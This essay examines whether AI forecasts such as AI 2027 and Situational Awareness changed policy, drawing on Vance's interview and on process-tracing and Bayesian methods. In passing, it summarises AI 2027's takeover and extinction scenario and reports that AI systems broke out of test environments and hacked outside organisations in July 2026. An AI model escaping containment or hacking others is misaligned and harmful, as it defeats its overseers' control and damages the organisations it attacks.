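# Did AI Forecasts Change Policy and Research? How Their Influence Is Traced and What the Evidence Shows

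## The forecasts and the claims made about their influence

AI forecasts are published estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, or of how likely it is to do great harm. For a long time, their writers and readers mostly came from the same small field. Since about 2020 the readership has grown, and in May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read one, a scenario called AI 2027. An official can read a forecast, and even agree with it, and still do what he would have done without it, but many admirers and critics of the forecasts assume that AI 2027 had an effect.

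A *timeline forecast* is a published estimate or scenario of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A *risk forecast* is a published probability or scenario of catastrophic harm from AI. Some documents contain both.

The forecasts often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Definitions differ, especially of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the work on AI 2027, told a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AGI is "a deliberately vague term", and he declined to argue about whether current systems already qualify. He defined superintelligence more strictly, as AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper.

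### The documents

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, now usually called Biological Anchors. She compared the growth of available computing power with several biology-based guesses at how much a human-level system would need. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the exercise gave roughly a 15% probability of "transformative AI" by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She had asked readers not to share the draft widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

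AI Impacts, a small research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, asking when machines will outperform humans and how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, would be. The answers are forecasts of both timelines and risk, and they show a range of opinion, unlike Cotra's forecast, which came from her own model.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Strictly speaking, the statement is hardly a forecast, since it contains neither a probability nor a date. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post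 that announced it, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject further into respectable debate. The Los Angeles Times reported the warning in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the same headline whether it was a marketing ploy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay series, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected AI systems to automate AI research soon afterwards, compressing a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He also expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that the free world had to stay ahead of China. The essays combine forecasts with advice, which makes their influence harder to judge because an official could take the advice without believing the dates.

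The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, published AI 2027 in April 2025 as its first major release. According to the project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. In its month-by-month account, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research in 2027, superintelligence follows within about a year, and an arms race between the United States and China pushes both countries to cut corners on safety. In one ending, humans go extinct. In the other, humans keep control of the AI, but very few of them hold power.

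The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the authors' shared central estimate. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for the rapid self-acceleration of AI research had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Much of the later debate about whether the forecast "failed" leaves this out.

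The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, explicitly as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The case for the plan still depends heavily on the forecast that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, because a government that expected it in 2060 would have little reason to negotiate a slowdown now.

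The forecast dates are not directly comparable because they refer to different events. Cotra's 2050 was the median date for software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, which she translated into a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth. Aschenbrenner's 2027 was for models able to do the work of an AI researcher. The two forecasts are compatible, though in practice people who expected such models soon also expected the economic transformation soon. Opinion has also shifted. In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander put the dates then under discussion somewhere between the late 2020s and the 2040s and judged Cotra's headline date about twenty years too late, though he credited most of her reasoning.

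### Competing accounts of their influence

Admirers of the forecasts start with readership, the easiest part of their case to document. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, introducing an interview about AI 2040, said that millions of people, including Vance, had read AI 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a lesson from such readership in *AI #117*: "Write That Essay. Someone might read it." Fortune reported that policymakers and national security officials had enthusiastically shared *Situational Awareness*, but named none of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that he had expected some general to read it and conclude, "This requires action."

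Some admirers go further and credit the forecasts with making the government take AI more seriously. When Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development in an emergency, Vance did not dismiss the idea, and one commenter on the forum LessWrong called this "an immensely positive outcome for any single piece of writing". Kokotajlo himself made a more modest claim on the Lawfare podcast, saying that AI 2027 had helped to advance the discourse. His claim is easier to defend because many people did discuss the scenario. Showing that it influenced the government would require identifying something the government did differently afterwards.

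Critics mostly agree that the forecasts had influence, but object to how it worked. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus charged that the United States had built "our entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea without sound analysis behind it. He wrote after Kokotajlo had moved his dates back, but the postponement did not last. By August 2026 Kokotajlo was telling Lawfare that 2030 struck him as a little late for superintelligence. The authors thank Marcus among their reviewers, so he had probably read the scenario before publication. His evidence for its influence is that Washington's talking points resembled the scenario's, and that podcasts he believed the White House was listening to had received its authors favorably. This evidence is suggestive at best, because officials could have picked up the same talking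 points from AI companies, and Marcus names no policy that would have been different without the scenario.

The charge that the forecasts fed an arms race applies most directly to Aschenbrenner, who wrote about a race that the free world had to win. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic community with close ties to AI safety research, complained to Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson worried that people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would use the essay, whatever Aschenbrenner himself believed.

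AI 2027 drew the same complaint, although it was meant to have the opposite effect, and a footnote expressed the hope that what it depicted would not come to pass. In a LessWrong exchange titled *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic SE Gyges replied that readers still took it as a warning about losing to China, and that if it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had "failed completely". Gyges cited the same answer from Vance that the admiring commenter had welcomed, because Vance had gone on to worry that China would not pause too. The commenter reasonably replied that people who make US policy had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade, and would have done so here without AI 2027. But if Vance would have worried about China without the scenario, he might also have been open to a pause without it.

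Another complaint is that forecasts distorted decisions by understating the urgency. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, that long timelines like Cotra's had been "in control of funding" at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT. He said the foundation's staff told him in person that her report and a colleague's low estimate of catastrophic risk represented the views that would decide whether his institute got grants. He invited people with inside knowledge to correct him, and several tried. One commenter on LessWrong thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk, because staff considered those easier to influence. If so, the median timeline the foundation published could have differed from the one its grants were aimed at. Alexander had taken the report's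 influence for granted in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, where he thought the report "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding".

Sceptics of the forecasts' influence are harder to find in print. In a discussion thread that Toby Tremlett (2026) opened for AI 2040, one commenter wondered whom such scenarios were for, given that politicians "don't know or care" about them. A single forum comment is weak evidence for more than the existence of that view. A better argument for scepticism comes from an AI governance expert who told Fortune that Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, took what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), likewise described the work as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations. Executives who already held these views could have carried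 them to Washington themselves. Packaging may still matter if it brings an idea to officials sooner.

An organisation that depends on donations benefits if people believe its last report had a large effect, and a critic's warning seems more urgent if the report he attacks is shaping national policy. Neither has much reason to argue that hardly anyone in government acted on the report. Their claims may still be true, but their agreement that a forecast was influential is weaker evidence than it first appears.

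### Why the answer matters, and how to look for it

Whether forecasts influence policy matters to forecasters deciding how to spend their time. The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on AI 2040, and its staff were unsure afterwards whether to attempt another scenario on that scale. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". He may be right, but if officials respond only to what new AI systems do, the same people might achieve more by drafting legislation in advance and waiting for a new system to prompt officials to act.

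A foundation that bases its grants on a forecast risks more than the cost of the report, because any error in the forecast carries over into the grants. Alexander estimates that Cotra's headline date was off by about two decades. Governments face a similar problem. Forecasters often revise their dates, and a government can respond sensibly to a revision only if it knows which of its decisions rested on the old date.

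The order of events cannot show that a forecast caused what followed it. A few weeks after AI 2040 came out, Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was very encouraged by a petition that had appeared since its publication, in which about a thousand AI company employees asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development. But in July 2026 the public also learned that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, and an employee could have signed because of that news without having read AI 2040.

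Four methods can trace a forecast's influence better than comparing dates. In process tracing, researchers take a single decision and look for the evidence that each step from forecast to decision should have left. Citation counts show which later papers and official documents refer to a forecast, and how often. Document analysis compares the wording and reasoning of strategies, speeches and drafts with those of the forecast that supposedly shaped them. In elite interviews, researchers ask people who took part in the decision or watched it closely whether the forecast influenced it.

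## What it means for a forecast to have influence

Each of these methods needs a definite claim to test. "AI 2027 influenced the White House" could mean that someone there read the scenario, that someone changed his mind because of it, or that American policy would be different if Kokotajlo and his colleagues had never published it.

### From reader to result

A forecast usually has to pass through several stages before it changes anything outside the heads of its readers.

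| Stage | What happens | Evidence that would show it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A decision-maker receives or reads the forecast, or hears a briefing on it | Her own statement, a briefing record | Whether she believed any of it |
| Belief change | She revises her view of when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it is | Statements from before and after she read it | Whether she raised the matter with anyone |
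| Agenda change | Her organisation starts discussing something it had ignored | Minutes, hearings, requests for advice | Whether the discussion led anywhere |
| Decision | Someone signs an order, awards a grant or drops a plan | The order itself and the drafts behind it | Whether it had any effect |
| Outcome | Conditions in the world change, for instance because a company delays a model | Data on whatever the decision aimed at | Whether the decision caused the change |

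People often claim one kind of influence on the evidence of another. The millions of readers that Rodriguez and Cox reported for AI 2027 are evidence of exposure. Marcus made a claim about decisions, but the matching talking points he cited show at best that officials were discussing the same things. A forecast can also influence a decision without reaching the person who makes it. A minister may sign what an adviser drafts without having heard of the forecast that persuaded the adviser, so her ignorance would not prove that the forecast had no influence.

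Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, asked Canadian social scientists how far their own research had progressed through a similar sequence of stages. Of the 1,229 who sent usable replies, 868 said they had passed results on to practitioners, 800 that practitioners had read and understood them, 630 that practitioners had cited their work, 534 that practitioners had tried to adopt the results, 460 that the results had influenced choices and decisions, and 412 that practitioners had applied them. These figures probably overstate the research's influence, since the scholars were reporting on their own work and an answer of "sometimes" over the past five years counted as success. They also don't provide a base rate for a single document such as AI 2027.

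The survey is more useful for showing what predicted success at each step. Scholars who put more effort into dissemination were more likely to get their results to practitioners and to see them cited, but this effort did not significantly predict influence on decisions. Users' receptiveness, roughly whether they found the research relevant, credible and timely, predicted every step up to and including influence. The scholars again judged this receptiveness themselves, so the finding is only suggestive. If forecasts behave similarly, promotion can bring them readers and citations, but how those readers act depends largely on what they were already looking for.

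### Ways of using a document

Officials who act after reading a forecast may have used it in different ways. Carol Weiss, an American researcher who studied how governments use social science, distinguished seven models of research use in 1979. *Use of post-graduate students' research in evidence informed health policies*, a Ugandan study that builds on her work, groups two of them as linear. In the knowledge-driven model, new knowledge creates an opportunity for policy. In the problem-solving model, officials facing a decision get a missing piece of information from research. A foundation would fit the problem-solving model closely if it needed a date for transformative AI before it could divide up its grants and took that date from Cotra.

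The remaining five models are less orderly and probably closer to how governments treat AI forecasts. Research may be one input among many, alongside experience, political insight and pressure (the interactive model). Officials may hold positions, fixed by interest or ideology, that research is unlikely to change (political), or they may cite research to delay a decision or deflect criticism (tactical). In Weiss's enlightenment model, no single study directly affects a policy, but concepts from a body of research gradually shape how policymakers think. Her last model treats research as part of a society's wider intellectual enterprise, in which research and policy both follow the thinking of their time. That model is a reason for caution about crediting *Situational Awareness* with a change in Washington, since an expert told Fortune that its contents were already common wisdom inside the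 AI labs.

Most researchers now use a shorter list of three types, which *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* traces to Weiss and later scholars, notably Pelz.

*Instrumental use* means using a document to choose an action, and it is the easiest kind of use to trace. *How are mathematical models and results from mathematical models of vaccine-preventable diseases used by global health organisations*, a study of a practice quite close to forecasting, reserves the term for decisions that can be traced to a specific piece of research. Yudkowsky's complaint that long timelines controlled Open Philanthropy's funding is a claim of instrumental use. Landry and colleagues also require that the user would not otherwise have made the decision. That condition is better kept separate, because a foundation could take its date from Cotra's report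 and divide its grants accordingly, but have divided them the same way using somebody else's estimate.

*Conceptual use* means using a document to change how one sees a problem. An official who saw AI as a matter of jobs and productivity might come to see it as something governments could lose control of, without having any policy in mind. *Looking for interaction*, a study of research use among Dutch local health officials, found conceptual use more common than the other types. Anyone who looks only for decisions that cite a forecast will therefore probably miss much of its effect. The same study also linked conceptual use to the officials' personal beliefs and interests, which makes it hard to separate readers whom a document changed from readers who liked it because they already partly agreed.

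*Symbolic use* means using a document to justify a choice already made. For example, an official who had wanted tighter export controls on chips for years could hand out copies of *Situational Awareness* the week it appeared. If the essays helped her persuade her colleagues, they influenced the decision, even though they didn't change her mind. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing the effect of research on policy, notes that policymakers may not admit to symbolic use or even be conscious of it, so a researcher tracing influence has to judge their motives.

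### Whether the forecast made a difference

A forecast has *counterfactual influence* on a decision if the decision would have differed in content or timing had nobody published the forecast. Suppose a president reads a forecast and a few months later orders companies to submit new AI models for testing before release. The order could have come about in several quite different ways.

The president may have acted because the forecast, a persuasive adviser and a coming election all gave her reason to. The forecast then made a *contribution*, as one of several causes that together were enough. If she would not have acted with any one of them missing, each had counterfactual influence. The forecaster and the adviser can then both truthfully say that the order would not exist without them, so credit for a decision can add up to more than 100%. If the other causes would have been enough without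 the forecast, it contributed without making a difference, like a single yes vote in a committee that passes a motion by seven to two.

*Acceleration* means that she would have issued the same order without the forecast, but later. This counts as counterfactual influence because the forecast changed the timing. Its importance depends on what would have happened in the interval. Issuing the order a year earlier matters a lot if companies would otherwise have released a dangerous model during that year, and very little if not.

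In a case of *overdetermination*, another cause would have produced the order anyway. Suppose that a week after she signs, criminals use an AI model to shut down part of the electricity grid, and that this alone would have led her to issue the same order. She did act on the forecast, but without it the country would have had the same rule seven days later. Overdetermination becomes more like acceleration as the gap gets longer. The forecast has almost no counterfactual influence if the other cause would have arrived the next day, but two years' worth if it would have arrived two years later.

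Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A historian explaining the order may only need to know that the forecast contributed to it, while a forecaster deciding whether to write another one needs to know whether it made a difference. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI 2027, so judging whether it made a difference requires evidence about what officials were going to do anyway. A draft of the president's order dated before the forecast's publication would be strong evidence against any influence on the order's content, though the forecast might still have prompted officials to return to the draft.

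### What Vance told Douthat

Vance's interview with Douthat on the podcast *Interesting Times* is the best-known evidence that an AI forecast reached the top of a government. Vance was in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV at the time, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). AI 2027 had been out for less than seven weeks. The interview was mostly about immigration, and Zvi reproduced the passages on AI at length.

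Vance began with jobs and was relaxed about them. He said that there were more bank tellers now than before the cash machine, expected truck drivers to get more sleep and better wages, and spoke of "a relatively slow pace of change". He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and said he had talked to the Pope that day about how technology was affecting relationships between young people. On security, he said that people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, or find AI interfering with communications in space. He said this worried him and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the podcast episode. He never named the paper, but Kokotajlo had recently been Douthat's guest, and nobody in the later argument doubted that Vance meant AI 2027.

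Douthat then asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and started to mention "the arms race component". Vance said he did not know. He said part of the problem was that China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He added that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the church would.

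Gyges complained that the scenario had failed and also that readers took it as a warning about China, but these complaints imply different effects on Vance. If the scenario failed, his view of a pause did not change, whereas if he learned from it to fear losing a race, it changed his mind in a direction its authors did not want. The commenter who defended the scenario thought that Vance's failure to dismiss a pause immediately suggested some real understanding of the danger of losing control of AI. Another participant was gloomier and thought that a pause would lose every time if the alternative was beating China.

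Vance had said that he did not know and asked a question about China. Zvi read this more generously than any of the others did. He took Vance to be willing to pause if a pause proved necessary and China paused too, and called that a good opening bid, though Vance had not gone that far.

The wording of the exchange weakens both sides' arguments. Douthat introduced both the pause and the arms race, the latter as something Vance had already described, so neither Vance's mention of a pause nor his worry about China can show that he got the idea from AI 2027. The commenter's other point, that Washington already saw new technology as a contest with China, is better supported than the claim of success, because there is independent evidence of what officials thought about China before April 2025. No comparable record shows what Vance thought about pausing AI before he read the scenario, so nobody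 can say that his view changed.

The interview does establish that Vance was exposed to the paper. He said without being asked that he had read it, and he had no obvious reason to make that up, although he may have studied it carefully or only skimmed it. The interview also suggests that the paper reached him by some route other than the podcast.

The transcript does not show that the paper changed the vice president's beliefs. The scenario's most distinctive claim is the speed of progress, and his remarks about jobs suggest, if anything, that he did not accept it, since a reader who expected superintelligence within about three years would be unlikely to discuss truck drivers' sleep. His comment about cybersecurity is closer to the scenario, but a vice president has other sources on that subject. He brought up the paper directly after listing his worries, which is consistent with two kinds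 of influence. The paper may have helped to cause those worries, which would be conceptual use, or he may have cited it to show that worries he already had were respectable, which would be symbolic use.

The exchange doesn't show a change in the government's agenda, and Vance named no decision he had made or recommended because of the scenario. Evidence of either would have to come from what he did later, including in 2026. A LessWrong commenter who broadly admired AI 2027 similarly warned against overestimating its success. He found Vance's engagement with the work impressive, but still a long way from Vance and others in the administration changing their actions or priorities because of it.

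The writer Patrick McKenzie, whom Zvi quoted, offered a better argument that the reading mattered. He pointed out that senior politicians and their staff will get information from somewhere, and if they aren't reading this essay, they may be getting it from a standard Vox explainer or a talking head on CNBC. McKenzie at least considers the counterfactual, but on his argument the benefit of AI 2027 depends on how much better it informed Vance than the alternative would have, and the interview offers no way to measure that.

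### Influence the author did not want

A forecast can also have *contrary influence*, which means it changes a decision in the direction opposite to the one its author intended. This is a form of counterfactual influence and needs the same proof, plus a record of what the author wanted. AI 2027 provides that record in a footnote. The same decision can therefore be contrary influence for one forecast but not for another. If a president spent heavily on AI to stay ahead of China because of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner would have got broadly what he asked for, but if she did it because of AI 2027, that forecast would have helped bring about the race it warned against.

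A forecast can have contrary influence even on readers who understand it correctly. A reader might accept everything AI 2027 claims about the power of superintelligence and conclude that his own country should build it first. The forecast would have changed his beliefs as intended but led him to the decision its authors feared. Gyges thought the writing encouraged this, because a contest with a Chinese company drives the plot and only American AI ever has a chance of turning out safe.

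Aaronson worried that people who already wanted to accelerate AI would use Aschenbrenner's essays, which would be symbolic use. It would be contrary influence only if Aschenbrenner did not want the acceleration and the essays helped those people achieve it.

Vance's answer is a poor example of contrary influence, though critics often treat it as one. As Zvi observed, the United States slows down from a position of strength in the scenario's better ending, so a reader who worried about the country pausing alone could have understood the scenario correctly. To show that AI 2027 pushed Vance towards a race, a critic would need evidence that he cared less about racing before he read it and later used it to argue for going faster.

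Gyges's broader claim, about how the story affects readers in general, would be easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either AI 2027 or a dry summary of the same forecast, then ask both groups whether their country should pause if its rival might not. This could show whether the thriller plot has the harmful effect on ordinary readers that Gyges attributes to it, though not how Vance himself reacted.

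## Process tracing and the tests it uses

Political scientists use process tracing to explain how one official came to a decision, by looking for evidence of each step along the way. The political scientist Alexander George borrowed the term in 1979 from cognitive psychology, where it meant studying the intermediate steps in people's thinking, and applied it to historical cases. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, explain the idea with a row of fifty fallen dominoes. An investigator can ask whether anyone heard them fall one after another, and look at how they are lying, to find out whether the first domino brought down the last or whether the wind or a bump to the table did.

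### Writing down what to look for

The following example is invented. In March a research group publishes a forecast that AI will soon be able to do most AI research, and warns that companies could keep their most capable models secret. In May a company releases a model that does far better than people expected. In June a senator introduces a bill that would make AI developers report their largest models to the government. The forecasters say their work led to the bill.

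To test this, a researcher first writes the claim as a chain of events: an aide read the forecast and briefed the senator, who changed her mind about how fast AI was moving and asked the Senate's lawyers for a bill, which they drafted. Each step should have left evidence, such as an email with the forecast attached, a briefing note, a difference between her February and April speeches, a dated request to the lawyers, or a series of drafts. The bill's contents can also help. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) proposes treating the detailed features of an outcome as things the supposed cause should have produced. A senator worried by this forecast would probably want her bill to cover models that companies use only internally, while a senator alarmed by the new release might cover only products on sale.

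The researcher then does the same for each serious rival explanation. One is a *capability shock*, a sudden demonstration of new AI ability such as the May release. If the release persuaded the senator, her office's emails should be about the new model, and her request to the lawyers should come after the release. If she had wanted such a bill for years, there should be an old draft. If a large AI company asked for the bill because it would burden smaller competitors, the company's lobbyists should appear in her calendar.

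The researcher starts looking for evidence only after listing the rival explanations. Bennett and Checkel recommend this order because researchers who begin with a favorite explanation tend to consider others only when they find something the favorite can't explain.

Some of the tests establish only that something happened. Mahoney, who has written on the logic of these tests, uses them to show that the first event happened, that the outcome happened, and that the first event caused the outcome. Vance's interview with Douthat establishes only a first event, that Vance read AI 2027.

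### Four tests

In 1997, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how certainly an explanation predicts it and whether other explanations predict it too. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) draws the same distinction by asking whether passing a test is necessary or sufficient for accepting the claim.

| Test | Passing is necessary | Passing is sufficient | Example for the claim that the forecast led to the bill |
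|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | No | No | The senator follows one of the forecasters on social media |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Someone who influenced her decision knew what was in the forecast before she made it |
| Smoking-gun | No | Yes | She wrote to her aide that she had opposed such a bill until she read the forecast, and asked for a draft |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | A full recording of the one meeting where she made up her mind has her giving the forecast as her reason |

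Failing a hoop test rules a claim out, but passing one doesn't confirm it. A smoking-gun test can confirm a claim, and failing it does little harm, because most senators who act on a forecast will never write an email saying so. Straws in the wind are weak individually, though several can add up. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science, so Collier suggests combining weaker tests to get the same result. His example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which hoop tests clear two suspects in the death of a racehorse trainer and a few individually weak clues together point to the remaining suspect, the horse.

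The same clue can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in another. Bennett and Checkel point out that a smoking gun in a suspect's hand means much less if the murder happened at a crowded shooting range. Likewise, passing a hoop test is weak evidence if almost everyone would pass it. If millions of people have read AI 2027, then finding a reader in a senator's office hardly raises the probability that it influenced her.

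The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on the researcher's assumptions. Suppose the bill applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the forecast recommended the same threshold. The match is close to a smoking gun if the threshold is an unusual figure that had never appeared elsewhere, but only a straw in the wind if it is a round number found in a dozen earlier proposals. The talking points that Marcus cited as evidence of AI 2027's influence are more like the round number.

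### Weighing the evidence with numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four names altogether, on the ground that evidence varies in strength by degree and not by type. They prefer to use Bayes' rule directly:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how many times as probable one explanation is as its rival before the researcher looks at a clue, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the clue is if the first explanation is true as it is if the rival is true. If the two explanations start out equally probable and the clue is four times as probable under the first, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which gives the first explanation a probability of 80%.

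To estimate the ratio, the researcher assumes one explanation is true, asks how surprising the clue would be, and then does the same for the rival. The rival has to be specific. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if it is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted the glove.

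Fairfield and Charman's real case is a Chilean reform of 2005 that abolished a tax break for the rich. Fairfield argued that the right-wing opposition gave in to avoid losing votes after the president publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. Informants from the governing coalition said that it had considered abolishing the tax break several times before but had always given up because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this clue about a thousand times more probable if her explanation was true than if the reform passed because Chile's institutions encourage consensus, since the same institutions had produced no consensus in earlier years. They judged it only about twice as probable under her explanation as under another rival, that the right's supporters no longer had much money at stake.

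The same method applies to the invented senator. Suppose the bill has only two possible explanations, the forecast or the May release, and that they start out equally likely. The researcher has three clues. All the numbers are made up.

| Clue | Probability if the forecast led to the bill | Probability if the release did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former aide told the researcher that the forecast persuaded the senator | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
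| A newspaper reported that the forecast persuaded her | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| She asked the lawyers for a draft within a week of the release | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

Multiplying gives 1 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4. Despite the awkward timing, the odds are 4 to 1 for the forecast, a probability of 80%.

The first clue is the aide's statement that the forecast persuaded her, not the persuasion itself. Fairfield and Charman insist on this distinction, and they criticise the methodologists Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen for trying to assess a source's accuracy separately from the explanations being compared. If the release led to the bill, the aide's story must be false, so the useful question is how likely he would be to tell it anyway, perhaps because he had recommended the forecast.

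Now suppose the newspaper's only source was the same aide. Once he has told the researcher his story, the article is equally likely whichever explanation is true. Its likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1, and the calculation becomes 1 × 4 × 1 × 1/4 = 1. The odds are back to even, because the earlier result favored the forecast only by counting the aide's account twice. If the reporter had done some checking of her own, the article's ratio would lie between 1 and 4.

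Bayes' rule requires this correction because the probability of each clue must be estimated given the clues already counted. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman had interviews with a finance ministry official and the former president, and they treated the two as a single clue because the men had presumably discussed the reform with each other. The correction matters for AI forecasts because a few people talk to many journalists and podcasters. If all the articles that mention Vance reading AI 2027 rely on the Douthat interview, they count as one clue.

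The calculation also assumed that the forecast and the release could not both have persuaded the senator, which is often unrealistic. The forecast may have persuaded her in March, and the release may have given her an opportunity to act in May. If so, the aide's story and the timing are both unsurprising, with a probability of, say, 0.8 each. If all three explanations start out equally probable and the newspaper article is given no weight, the combined explanation has a probability of two thirds and the other two have one sixth each. The even odds between the forecast and the release were correct, but the calculation left out the most probable explanation. Fairfield and Charman therefore say that a researcher who thinks of a new explanation has to start the calculation again. Even the combined explanation would not prove counterfactual influence, since the release alone might have been enough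 to persuade her.

### When missing evidence counts

Often the researcher finds no email or briefing note showing that a forecast had influence. The more likely she was to find one if the claim of influence were true, the more its absence counts against that claim. Bennett and Checkel cite the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Large weapons programmes would have left documents and equipment, and American forces spent months looking for them and questioning officials who would have known. When they found nothing, nearly all observers concluded that the weapons had never been there. A quick search, or a search for something easy to hide, would not have justified that conclusion.

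How much missing evidence counts against influence depends on how likely influence was to leave that evidence. Suppose a forecast that shaped a government strategy had a 90% chance of appearing in its footnotes, and a forecast that didn't shape it would never appear. A missing footnote then cuts the odds of influence by a factor of ten. If the chance were only 5%, a missing footnote would barely change the odds. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) therefore tells researchers to ask how the people involved decide whether to leave traces of their actions and motives.

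How much a missing record counts against an AI forecast's influence depends on the source. Officials may read a forecast without citing it, and bills have no bibliographies, so a missing citation in a bill is not evidence that the forecast had no influence. A missing citation is stronger evidence in a long strategy document that cites dozens of similar reports. Informal conversations leave no written record, so missing paperwork is weak evidence against a claim that an adviser passed on the forecast in person. But if the adviser and the official both remember the conversation and neither remembers the forecast coming up, that is evidence against the claim.

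Classified briefings are harder to trace because the public record would probably look the same whether or not an intelligence official had briefed the president on a forecast. Silence in that record is therefore not evidence for or against a briefing. Bennett and Checkel say that unavailable evidence limits how confident anyone can be in an explanation, and they suggest predicting what the secret files will contain before they become public. Checkel did this in a study of how officials in international organisations persuade one another, and meeting minutes released later matched his predictions. Someone who believes that a classified briefing on *Situational Awareness* changed American policy could likewise publish the date and participants they expect the archives to show.

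The absence of any mention of the forecast counts most as evidence when the researcher has all the emails and drafts from the period of the decision, and they include long discussions of the new model. The set must be complete because officials who control an archive may release only what makes them look good.

### How far to trust the result

The numbers are an obvious weakness. A sceptic could put the probability that the aide would falsely credit the forecast at 0.4 instead of 0.2, and nobody could prove him wrong. The corrected odds in the original two-way comparison would then fall from even to 2 to 1 against the forecast. Fairfield and Charman admit that researchers cannot specify such probabilities unambiguously, and that putting figures on them can give a false impression of precision. The problem is worst when clues point in different directions, as they do here, because small changes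 can then reverse the conclusion. The method is also laborious. Their full analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

In *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021), Charman, Fairfield and Bennett are much more positive than their critics about what the approach can do for qualitative research. Some of its benefits don't depend on exact numbers. The sceptic and the forecaster can see that they disagree about the aide's motives, not the timing, so they know what to investigate next. They can also try several starting odds and see whether the conclusion survives. In *A Seminal Achievement* (2022), Bennett argued that even researchers who never assign a number can avoid errors by understanding the logic. Anyone can spot double counting, for example, without arithmetic.

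Another worry is that a researcher can fit a story to almost any set of facts. If the senator never received the forecast, perhaps her aide did. If he didn't either, perhaps he heard about it on a podcast. Each change is plausible, but together they make the claim impossible to refute. Bennett and Checkel answer that the more a researcher changes an explanation, the more new predictions he must derive from it and test. The new evidence can come from the same case if it is independent of the evidence that suggested the change. For example, the podcast explanation predicts that the aide listened to the episode before the senator made up her mind.

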